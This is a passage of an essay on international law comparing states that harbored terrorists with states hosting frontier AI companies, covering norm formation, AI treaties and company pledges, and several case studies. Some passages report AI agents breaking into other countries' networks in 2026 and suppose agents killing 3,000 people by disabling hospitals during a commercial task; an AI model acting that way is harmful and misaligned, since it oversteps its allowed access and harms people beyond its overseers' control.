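In September 2001, the norm against terrorism still lacked an agreed definition of terrorism. In 1972, days after Palestinian gunmen killed eleven Israelis at the Munich Olympics, the UN secretary-general asked the General Assembly to discuss measures against terrorism. The Assembly agreed, but expanded the item's title to include a study of the "misery, frustration, grievance and despair" that drive some people to violence. Some governments refused to proceed without a definition that clearly exempted national liberation struggles. Others thought a definition was unattainable and studying causes would only delay action. Perera reports that a committee was still negotiating a comprehensive convention in 2008.

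The 1970 declaration is ambiguous on the same point. It forbids states to tolerate terrorists, but also allows peoples forcibly denied self-determination to "seek and receive support" in resisting. A government that sheltered an armed movement could therefore say it was helping a people to free itself.

Governments were still far apart on terrorism two months before the September 11 attacks. In replies to a UN survey, published in the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, Israel and Syria both condemned terrorism, but each regarded the other as guilty of it. Israel condemned terrorism whatever its motives and complained that certain member states supported groups that targeted Israeli civilians. Syria distinguished terrorism from legitimate resistance to foreign occupation, and called occupation itself the most heinous form of terrorism.

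The treaties also did not apply to everyone. The convention on bombings exempts the official activities of a state's armed forces because other laws govern those activities, and the American Senate committee insisted on stating this exemption explicitly. So, strictly speaking, the norm did not treat the act as wrong "whoever does it." Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the committee, doubted that the world's more than 180 countries would ever agree on a suitable definition of terrorism.

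States also enforced the norm selectively. Afghanistan's delegate told the Security Council in 1999 that the Taliban had "Pakistani mentors," but the Council imposed no sanctions on Pakistan for backing them. The Council voted for the arms embargo against the Taliban in December 2000 but did not ask for a mechanism to monitor it until the end of July 2001, according to a United Nations chronology. The United States let Orlando Bosch stay, a Cuban exile whom Cuba accused of helping to blow up an airliner with 73 people on board in 1976, though a Venezuelan court acquitted him. The US Justice Department ordered his deportation in 1989, citing his long record of terrorist violence, but the government released him the next year and he lived in Miami until his death.

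Defenders of the norm can answer that most of these disputes were about hard cases, and that a norm can be vague about those and still clearly cover al-Qaeda. Syria's exception for resistance to occupation did not obviously cover the killing of Kenyan office workers, and the Council adopted Resolution 1267 unanimously.

### How prohibition norms form

The political scientist Ethan Nadelmann studied bans on piracy, the slave trade, hijacking and drug trafficking in a 1990 article, *Global Prohibition Regimes*. He found that most pass through five stages. In the first, most societies consider the activity legitimate, at least for some people, and governments often take part in it. Then religious groups, legal scholars and other campaigners redefine it as an evil. Next they press all governments to make it a crime and sign treaties against it. If they succeed, criminal law and police action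 follow in much of the world. In the last stage, which some bans never reach, the activity survives only on a small scale and in out-of-the-way places.

Nadelmann argued that bans tend to fail when the activity takes little money or expertise, is easy to hide, has no victim likely to report it and meets a strong demand. The drug trade has all of these features. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide and takes enormous resources, so a ban on it would be easier to enforce in those respects. But demand for AI is far greater than demand for any illegal drug, and once a model's weights are on the internet, copying them is as easy as any activity Nadelmann studied.

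Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a simpler cycle in their 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments to adopt a rule. Once enough have done so, the rest follow quickly in a "cascade", often because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community. Eventually people take the rule for granted. The cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the rule. It also depends on the states that the rule needs to achieve its purpose.

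They infer a norm from how people talk about breaking it. For example, the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea. It would have had no reason to do so if it saw nothing wrong with using them, so the explanation showed that it recognized a growing norm against landmines.

The two theories, together with the history of terrorism law, suggest five things to look for:

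1. A defined act that the rule forbids.
2. A treaty or resolution that forbids it.
3. A duty on hosts to stop private actors from doing it.
4. Sanctions against hosts that fail in the duty.
5. Shame among those who break the rule, or at least a felt need to deny or excuse what they did.

Terrorism met the second, third and fourth tests by September 2001. It met the first only piecemeal, through treaties on particular crimes such as hijacking and hostage-taking. The evidence on shame is mixed. Bin Laden told ABC in 1998 that the terrorism he practiced was commendable. But the Taliban condemned the September 11 attacks and defended bin Laden, their guest, by denying that he could have carried them out, a defense that conceded the attacks were wrong.

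### Rules on how AI is used

Almost everything governments have agreed about AI concerns how people may use it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that day, but China did not. The treaty requires parties to ensure that governments' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives them some choice about how to deal with private companies. It does not apply to national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes most research on unreleased systems, where a superintelligence would first appear. Parties must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but they need not consider whether some systems should exist.

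In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries cosponsored it. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" non-military AI systems and urges countries to share the benefits. That July, China sponsored a resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Both resolutions treat AI as something states should want more of, provided it is safe.

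In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules. Even so, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that September that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. When the Assembly voted on the members of the panel in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against.

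Altman and Amodei told the Security Council on September 23, 2026, that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. The Council, which had given the Taliban a 30-day deadline, is not known to have issued any order since the briefing to a country that hosts an AI company, and either of the two main host countries could veto one.

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would restrain either of them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this restricts only one use of AI. After Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was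 due by November, the month Trump spoke against international regulation at the Shenzhen summit.

An incident channel would still be useful. If a model trained in one country attacked networks in the other, the victim could raise the matter at once instead of waiting three months for a company's email, as Australia did. The channel would also make it harder for either host to claim ignorance. But it would only require the two countries to discuss accidents, which is a much weaker duty than preventing them.

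### What the companies have promised

The nearest thing to an international rule against building a dangerous system came from the companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define a level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

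The companies' commitments meet part of the first test, although each company chose its own threshold. They do not meet the others, because they are voluntary, impose nothing on host states and carry no penalty for a company that breaks them. A company can also rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A state that left the hijacking convention because other states still sheltered hijackers would have misunderstood the convention's purpose, but a company without a treaty has no assurance that its rivals will stop too.

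On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable, NDTV Profit reported. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force."

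The accord involves the host government directly, and a foreign state could cite it as proof that Washington knows the work needs supervision. An auditor with real access might also find warning signs like those OpenAI missed in June. But the accord assumes that the companies will keep building and regulates how they do it. It gives foreigners no right to complain if the auditors are ignored or never appointed.

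The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to stay ahead in AI development, which it does itself and does not want to forbid. These controls resemble sanctions, the fourth test, in that they deprive Chinese developers of hardware, but they are not a response to China breaking a rule. The sanctions on the Taliban would have ended once bin Laden was in custody, whereas the chip controls would remain however carefully Chinese companies trained their models.

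### Calls to stop and calls to build

People outside government have gone further. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its more than 100,000 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, the statement concerns building superintelligence rather than using it.

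The signatories resemble the campaigners in Nadelmann's second stage, who declare an accepted activity evil. Their agreement across party lines helps them, because such campaigns often fail when only one party supports the cause. But in an earlier letter, in March 2023, the same institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company paused.

Some of the people who build the systems now want to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head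 of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported three days later.

Amodei's position is much milder than the *Statement on Superintelligence*. He wants AI development to go ahead at a pace that lets safety work keep up. The norm against terrorism condemned hijacking outright, whereas a norm based on his view would condemn only careless or hasty development. A host would violate it by failing to supervise its AI companies, not by allowing them to exist.

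Many governments are moving in the opposite direction. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety," and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's mild declaration. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France, whereas Sudan welcomed bin Laden's money but did not publicize it this way. The United Arab Emirates is building a huge data center complex in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI among its partners, and Australian security agencies want frontier developers to train models in Australia.

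Some scholars also argue that AI arms control would be a mistake. John McGinnis, the law professor who would postpone regulation, wrote in 2010 that a ban on developing dangerous AI would be nearly impossible to verify. He argued that law-abiding countries would comply while the worst governments cheated and built the first powerful systems. He preferred to support research on AI that would be friendly to humans.

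McGinnis was writing when a few researchers with ordinary computers could do leading work. A frontier training run now needs a data center that is visible in satellite images, so a ban would be easier to verify than he expected, at least until more efficient algorithms make such centers unnecessary. His point about cheating remains strong, because a developer can disguise a training run as ordinary business, and neither the United States nor China would accept a halt on trust. This is a reason for inspections, and it is a much stronger objection to a halt by one country alone than to a joint one.

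### Whether a norm is forming

No norm against building superintelligence exists yet. In Nadelmann's terms, campaigners have declared the activity an evil and begun to press for a ban, but governments have not made it a crime. By Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb, a norm cascade would need about 65 of the UN's 193 members. No country is known to have prohibited building superintelligence on its territory. The United States and China matter most to the result and are the least inclined to join. The campaign against landmines could succeed widely without either of them, because each country that gave up its mines made its own fields safer. But a ban on superintelligence that left out these two main hosts would leave nearly all the danger in place.

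A narrower norm, against losing control of AI agents, has made more progress. After the intrusions of 2026, OpenAI apologized to Australia, and American officials did not claim that its agents were entitled to break into other people's computers. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, such apologies and excuses are evidence of a norm. But these did not concern the attempt to build more powerful agents. Trump boasted about that attempt, saying in Shenzhen that Americans had just invented superintelligence. The companies are less sure of themselves, and often say that if they did not build such systems, less careful developers would, which is the kind of excuse people offer when they expect disapproval.

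The history of terrorism law suggests how the broader norm might develop. Governments agreed to prohibit hijacking airliners without ever agreeing on what terrorism was. They may never agree on what superintelligence is either, but they could still prohibit particular acts, such as training a model above a set amount of computation without a license, or letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision. The limit on computation would have to fall as algorithms improved. A treaty could also apply to companies directly. The convention on financing terrorism already requires each party to be able to hold a company liable when the people who manage it commit the offense.

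### What follows from the missing norm

No established norm prohibits frontier AI development today, so the host of an AI company is not violating one in the way the Taliban were. When Bush told the Taliban to surrender bin Laden, he could point to a rule that they had heard many times and that the UN Security Council had applied to them by name. If a foreign government such as China's told Washington to stop a training run, it would be asking Washington to obey a rule it had made up itself. Washington could fairly reply that it had no warning that the work was forbidden, and that the other government's opinion of the danger was worth no more than its own.

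The lack of a comparable norm for AI does not defeat the fourth premise, because the no-harm rule also covers activities that nobody has prohibited, such as the operation of the Trail smelter. It does change what the duty requires. Afghanistan had to close the camps altogether, whereas the host of a dangerous but permitted industry has to license it, inspect it and limit the risk.

Norms of this kind usually follow disasters. The hijacking convention came in December 1970, three months after Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners and blew them up, and it was in force within ten months. Of the first 26 states to join the convention on financing terrorism, 22 did so after September 11, according to UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*. The convention on bombings grew from 29 parties to 45 in the five weeks before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations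 reported in late November. If AI law develops in the same way, the current lack of a norm shows mainly that the disaster has not happened yet, and a prohibition will arrive only after a catastrophe. The catastrophe that most worries the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave nobody able to draft a prohibition.

A skeptic can object that governments may have decided against prohibiting superintelligence, rather than just being slow to act. Governments knew before September 11 that murder was wrong, but they disagree about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and most of them expect large benefits from AI. This is a fair objection, but the judgment deserves less weight when it comes from the governments that stand to gain most. The leading slave-trading states of the eighteenth century also saw no need for a norm against the slave trade. Still, the dispute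 over AI is largely about facts, so condemnation alone will not settle it, and evidence that the systems cannot be controlled would do more to bring about a prohibition than more signatures would.

The United States and China cannot base too much of their defense on the absence of a norm, because one can hardly form while both resist it. Their resistance is lawful, since international law lets a state decline to join a new treaty. But it would be circular for them to cite the lack of a prohibition as proof that other countries have no grounds for complaint.

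## Cases that change one difference at a time

A frontier AI company differs from al-Qaeda in its legality, value, intentions and several other respects, including the missing norm. Because nearly all these differences occur together, comparing the two cases does not show which ones matter. The table adds two historical cases and three invented ones that combine the differences in other ways.

| Host and private actor | Lawful at home | Valuable to host | State-backed | Open | Grave harm done | Harm intended | Condemned by a norm |
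|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban and al-Qaeda, 2001 | tolerated | slightly | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| United States and AI companies, 2026 | yes | very | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| West Germany and Imhausen-Chemie, 1989 | no | slightly | no | no | no | by its customer | partly |
| Russia and ransomware groups, 2021 | no, but tolerated | slightly | no | partly | mostly financial | yes | partly |
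| Training run outside a treaty | yes | very | no | yes | no | no | among members |
| Secret government project | yes | very | entirely | no | no | unclear | no |
| Company whose system has killed | yes | very | partly | partly | yes | no | no |

Several differences change together in the historical cases, but these cases show how governments responded to such demands. The invented cases isolate a single difference better, though nobody can check how states would behave in them.

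### West Germany and the Rabta plant

In the 1980s Libya built a chemical complex at Rabta, near Tripoli, and defended it with anti-aircraft missiles. Libya claimed that it made medicines there, while the United States believed it was preparing to make poison gas. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* reports that private firms from about a dozen countries helped build the plant and that Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company, played the central role. West Germany was therefore the host state, although the feared weapons would belong to Libya.

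Bonn's intelligence service warned as early as April 1980 that East and West German experts were helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant, according to a chronology in the Congressional Record's *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989). But for more than five years the service also wrongly believed that Libya had such a plant at another site, Abu Kammash, and it withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders and Remacle, 1991) raises the possibility that this error made Bonn slower to act on Rabta.

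West German export controls were also weak. By the end of 1986 the authorities were investigating twelve firms suspected of helping foreign chemical weapons programs, but they had to drop the charges because the firms had broken no law. The export licensing office had about 80 staff to review some 80,000 applications a year.

The United States first raised Rabta privately with Bonn. When Bonn did not act, Washington went public, just before an international conference on chemical weapons in Paris in January 1989. Bonn's angry denials strained relations for several days, until the West German government acknowledged "indications" that the Americans were right, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Weapons of Ill Repute'* recounts. On January 10 it announced that it had ordered several firms to end their deals with Libya and would tighten export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times'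 *W. Germans Tighten Export Controls, Plan Penalties* (1989).

Changing the law took 22 more months. Zanders and Remacle include an account by the Berlin researcher Joachim Badelt of how industry resisted. In February 1989 the government proposed prison terms of 2 to 15 years for helping to make chemical or biological weapons, even if the offender worked abroad. It also planned to triple the licensing office's staff. Industry representatives objected that having to investigate the true purpose of their exports would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Members of the governing parties then cut the minimum sentence to one year, which a court could suspend. In May 1990 several US senators wrote to the president of the West German parliament urging a quick vote. The opposition used its majority in the upper house to restore the two-year minimum, and the law took effect on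 November 11, 1990.

Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the company's former head, had meanwhile received a five-year sentence. He pleaded guilty to breaking the export law and evading taxes but not to supplying substances for poison gas, according to JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*. A court sentenced three more Germans in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

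The Rabta case supports a duty to prevent even without prior deaths or a treaty ban, both of which a defender of AI's host states might think essential. The plant had killed nobody when the United States made its demand, and no treaty yet banned making chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use, and the United States was itself producing new ones. West Germany still accepted that it had to stop its companies from helping.

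The United States did not assert either of the stronger conclusions against West Germany. Imhausen had reportedly contracted with Salzgitter Industriebau, a subsidiary of a group owned by the West German government, but the United States did not treat the plant as West Germany's own act. George H. W. Bush, then president-elect, publicly defended Chancellor Helmut Kohl as a strong opponent of chemical weapons. His administration later hinted at military action against the Rabta plant. West Germany opposed attacking even the plant and preferred a United Nations inspection, according to JTA's *Politics Delay West German Law to Bar Export of Lethal Chemicals*.

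West Germany was easy to press because it depended on American troops for its defense and had little to lose by giving up one chemical company. It resisted when the new rules threatened to burden every exporter. A demand to restrain frontier AI would burden a whole valuable industry from the start, so Washington or Beijing would probably resist harder than Bonn did.

### Russia and the ransomware groups

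Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By 2021 several groups were carrying out ransomware attacks from Russia, where the authorities largely left them alone as long as they avoided Russian targets. That May, an attack by a group called DarkSide led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast to shut it for several days. In early July another group, REvil, hit about 1,500 businesses, according to DW. *Latest hack to test Biden's vow for consequences for Russia* (Madhani and Tucker, 2021) treated the July attack as a test of President Biden's promise to respond firmly.

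Biden telephoned President Putin on July 9. He told reporters afterward that when ransomware came from Russian soil, even without state sponsorship, "we expect them to act if we give them enough information." PBS's *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals* reported that he answered yes when asked whether there would be consequences if Russia did nothing. According to The Moscow Times (2021), the White House did not believe the Kremlin was behind the attacks but faulted it for failing to clamp down on the criminals.

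Biden was much more careful than Bush had been in 2001. He did not attribute the attacks to Russia, and he accepted that the United States had to supply evidence first. His demand amounts to the duty to prevent, although the United States denies that international law imposes such a duty in cyberspace. After July 2021, Australia could make the same demand of the American government in almost the same words, and the United States would struggle to explain why Russia should stop private hackers while it need not stop an AI company's agents.

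The Kremlin replied that American agencies had sent it no requests in the previous month. REvil's websites went offline a few days after the call, and neither government explained why. The sites later came back, and in October American agencies and foreign partners reportedly hacked the group's servers and forced it offline again. On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had acted against 14 alleged members at the request of the United States. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and the cooperation collapsed. Russian courts eventually convicted eight people, four of whom were released in 2025 because they had already served their time.

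These groups meant to do harm, had done it repeatedly and were criminals by any country's standards. Even so, the United States did not claim a right to bomb their offices. One reason is that the damage was mostly financial and probably fell short of an armed attack. Another is that Russia has nuclear weapons. The case does not show which reason mattered more, but it shows that intended harm and a tolerant host are not enough in practice to license the use of force. Both reasons also apply to the AI intrusions of 2026, which did less damage than the pipeline attack and came from companies in another nuclear power.

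Russia's arrests also show how fragile a host's cooperation can be. The FSB acted during a brief period when Moscow wanted something from Washington. Moscow then lost interest, although the groups' legal position had not changed. An incident channel between the United States and China could fail in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan.

### A training run outside a treaty

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have joined a treaty that bans very large training runs. A country that never joined hosts a company that announces a run ten times over the limit. The run is legal there, and the company has harmed nobody.

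MIRI has drafted such a treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article I requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders, so a government would break the treaty by letting a private company develop it. The article would make the fourth premise of the harboring argument an explicit obligation. Members must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence from being developed in countries outside the treaty.

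Article IV limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | no oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | report to the treaty's agency, which may refuse or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | banned |

The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³ operations. Both limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the longer paper in which MIRI's researchers defend a revised draft. The illustrative one-gigawatt data center described earlier, at 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 42 minutes.

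MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match the results of a 2.7 × 10²⁵-operation training run with 10²⁴ operations three years later. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

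Article II adds a presumption that any developer who exceeds the limits without permission aims to create superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This would apply even to a company that wanted only a better translation program. Members can agree to treat one another's companies this way, but their agreement doesn't show what a company in another country intends.

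### Protective Actions and self-defense

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or intends to do so imminently. These actions include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a member must first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use these actions to seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

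These safeguards are stricter than anything the United States accepted in 2001. But the treaty's agency reviews an action only after it has begun, so a member can bomb before it has to defend its evidence.

The draft bases the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that self-defense may have to be pre-emptive because superintelligence could arrive quickly. The ordinary test requires that an attack be imminent, but Article XII requires only that somebody be about to begin forbidden work. People already use models trained above the 10²⁴ limit every day, so crossing it cannot by itself show that an attack is near.

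A defender can answer that Article XII is meant for real emergencies, such as an outsider about to lose control of a superintelligence. But in such an emergency, other states would have a serious claim to self-defense even without the treaty, and the treaty cannot create that claim if evidence of the emergency is missing.

Unlike countries that never joined, members have each agreed in advance not to regard a measured Protective Action as aggression. The African Union's founding treaty similarly gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Such consent can be challenged, because the UN Charter's ban on force prevails over other treaties and lawyers disagree about whether a government can agree to a future attack on its own territory.

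*An International Agreement* cites precedents such as the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. These show that states attack dangerous projects, but they do not establish a right to do so. The paper's better example is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The sanctions that followed bound every state because the Security Council imposed them.

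### Whether a treaty can bind outsiders

The drafters have a strong practical reason for including outsiders. A superintelligence built in a country outside the treaty would endanger members as much as one built inside it. *An International Agreement* estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that some other developer might catch up in a couple of years if China stopped too. MIRI adds that members' companies could move forbidden research abroad and their engineers could follow, and that cautious governments would hesitate to join if they expected reckless ones to overtake them.

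Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The outside state therefore does not breach MIRI's treaty by allowing the run. It would be bound only if it accepted the obligation in writing or if the rule became customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A state that had consistently objected while the custom was forming could still claim an exemption.

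Members can still restrict their own trade without the outsider's consent. The draft bars them from selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. MIRI points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. If the countries that control this supply chain joined, an outsider could hardly build a large new data center. Members can also offer supervised computing power to outsiders that agree to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, likewise barred its members from trading controlled chemicals with outsiders, and every UN member eventually joined.

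The objection to going further is that a group of states cannot outlaw an outsider's lawful industry by agreeing among themselves. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Members that support the Commission's ban may condemn this and refuse to buy the meat, but they have no right to enforce the ban by sinking Japan's ships. A coalition with the power to outlaw foreign industries could also use it against a competitor. The United States and China would be especially tempted, because MIRI's treaty would freeze AI development while they were ahead.

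The drafters can reply that Japanese whaling does not endanger people in other countries, while an uncontrollable AI system might kill them. The reply is sound, but it relies on the no-harm rule rather than the treaty, and that rule already binds the outsider. The treaty can strengthen a complaint under the rule. Once most governments, including those of the two leading AI powers, had judged such training runs too dangerous to allow, the outsider could not plausibly claim that it had not been warned. It would need to show that it had examined the danger and had good reasons for allowing the run.

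The outsider therefore has the duty to prevent, although that duty comes from general law. The work is not attributable to the outsider, which merely permits it. Other states may not use force against the outsider unless the danger meets the ordinary test for self-defense or the Security Council authorizes an attack. Council action would be more realistic than it is today, because the United States and China would both want the outsider to stop. If Britain, France and Russia did not object, the Council could order the outsider to halt the run, as it ordered the Taliban to surrender bin Laden.

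Without such an order, an outsider that kept catching up might break up the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that members could try to invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in narrow circumstances lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental, unforeseen change. He would let members withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The state would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. Such actions are easier to justify against a former member than against a country that never joined, since the former member at least accepted the terms once.

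### A secret government project

Suppose a government tries to build superintelligence itself at a hidden military site. No treaty forbids the project, and it has harmed nobody. This case differs from the present situation in both state backing and openness.

The harboring doctrine no longer applies, because there is no private actor to harbor. The conduct is automatically attributed to the state, but training a model in secret is an international wrong only if it breaches some obligation, such as the duty to assess serious risks to other countries and consult them. The duty to prevent harm still applies, and is harder to escape, because the government cannot blame a company or claim ignorance of its own project.

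Whether force would be lawful depends mostly on evidence that the government plans to disarm its rivals, and secrecy does not prove such a plan. A government that had read about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might hide a project only because it expected sabotage. A rival would also know less about a hidden project than about a commercial one, and the invasion of Iraq shows that governments can go to war on suspicion when they lack information.

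The Soviet Union ran a comparable project. It joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly built an enormous weapons program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. A defector revealed the scale of the work to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. The weapons were illegal and the state was plainly responsible, but neither government claimed a right to bomb the laboratories. Soviet nuclear weapons were no doubt one reason for their restraint.

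A treaty would help here by letting other countries demand an inspection. Under MIRI's draft, a suspected member would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and a refusal would be evidence against it. In the website version, a majority of a 15-member council can order the inspection. In *An International Agreement*, the council begins with only the United States and China and must approve inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own hidden site. The other would then have to rely on its spies, whose work the agreement explicitly supports.

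### A lawful company whose system has killed

In the last case, a company's AI agents disable hospitals and water plants in several countries while pursuing an ordinary commercial task, and 3,000 people die. The company intended none of this. The victims' governments ask the host to shut the system down until independent experts have examined it. The host declines, saying that the company is working on a repair and that the national economy depends on the system.

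The Boeing 737 MAX is a milder case. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed. The American regulator at first saw no basis for grounding it, but did so two days after China. Other governments could protect themselves without American consent by keeping the plane out of their airspace. Keeping out an AI system that breaks into networks is much harder, so the victims in the invented case need the host to act.

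The host clearly has a duty to prevent further deaths, because after the first ones it knows that the system is dangerous and has the power to switch it off. Neither the company's legal status nor its economic value excuses the host if it refuses. If more people die, the host owes compensation for its own failure, as Britain did over the *Alabama*.

Attribution is less certain, because declining to stop a company falls short of adopting its conduct. If the host learned that the system was killing people and ordered the company to keep it running, perhaps because the host's army relied on it, the host would come close to what Iran did over the American embassy. That order could make the later deaths attributable to the state, but probably not the first 3,000.

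The case for force depends on what the system is doing now. If it has stopped killing people and the danger has passed, an attack would be an unlawful reprisal. If people are still dying and the host state will not act, the victim states no longer have to rely on a forecast of harm. They would still have to argue that a private company's system can commit an armed attack without anyone intending one, which remains unsettled. They would also have to show that they could not protect themselves by blocking the system's traffic or disabling it remotely.

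If they could show this, their case for striking the data center would be about as strong as the American case for striking al-Qaeda's camps in October 2001. It would be weaker on intent, but it could be stronger on whether force would work, because destroying the building would end the killing if the system ran only there. The same argument would not justify overthrowing the host's government, as the United States overthrew the Taliban.
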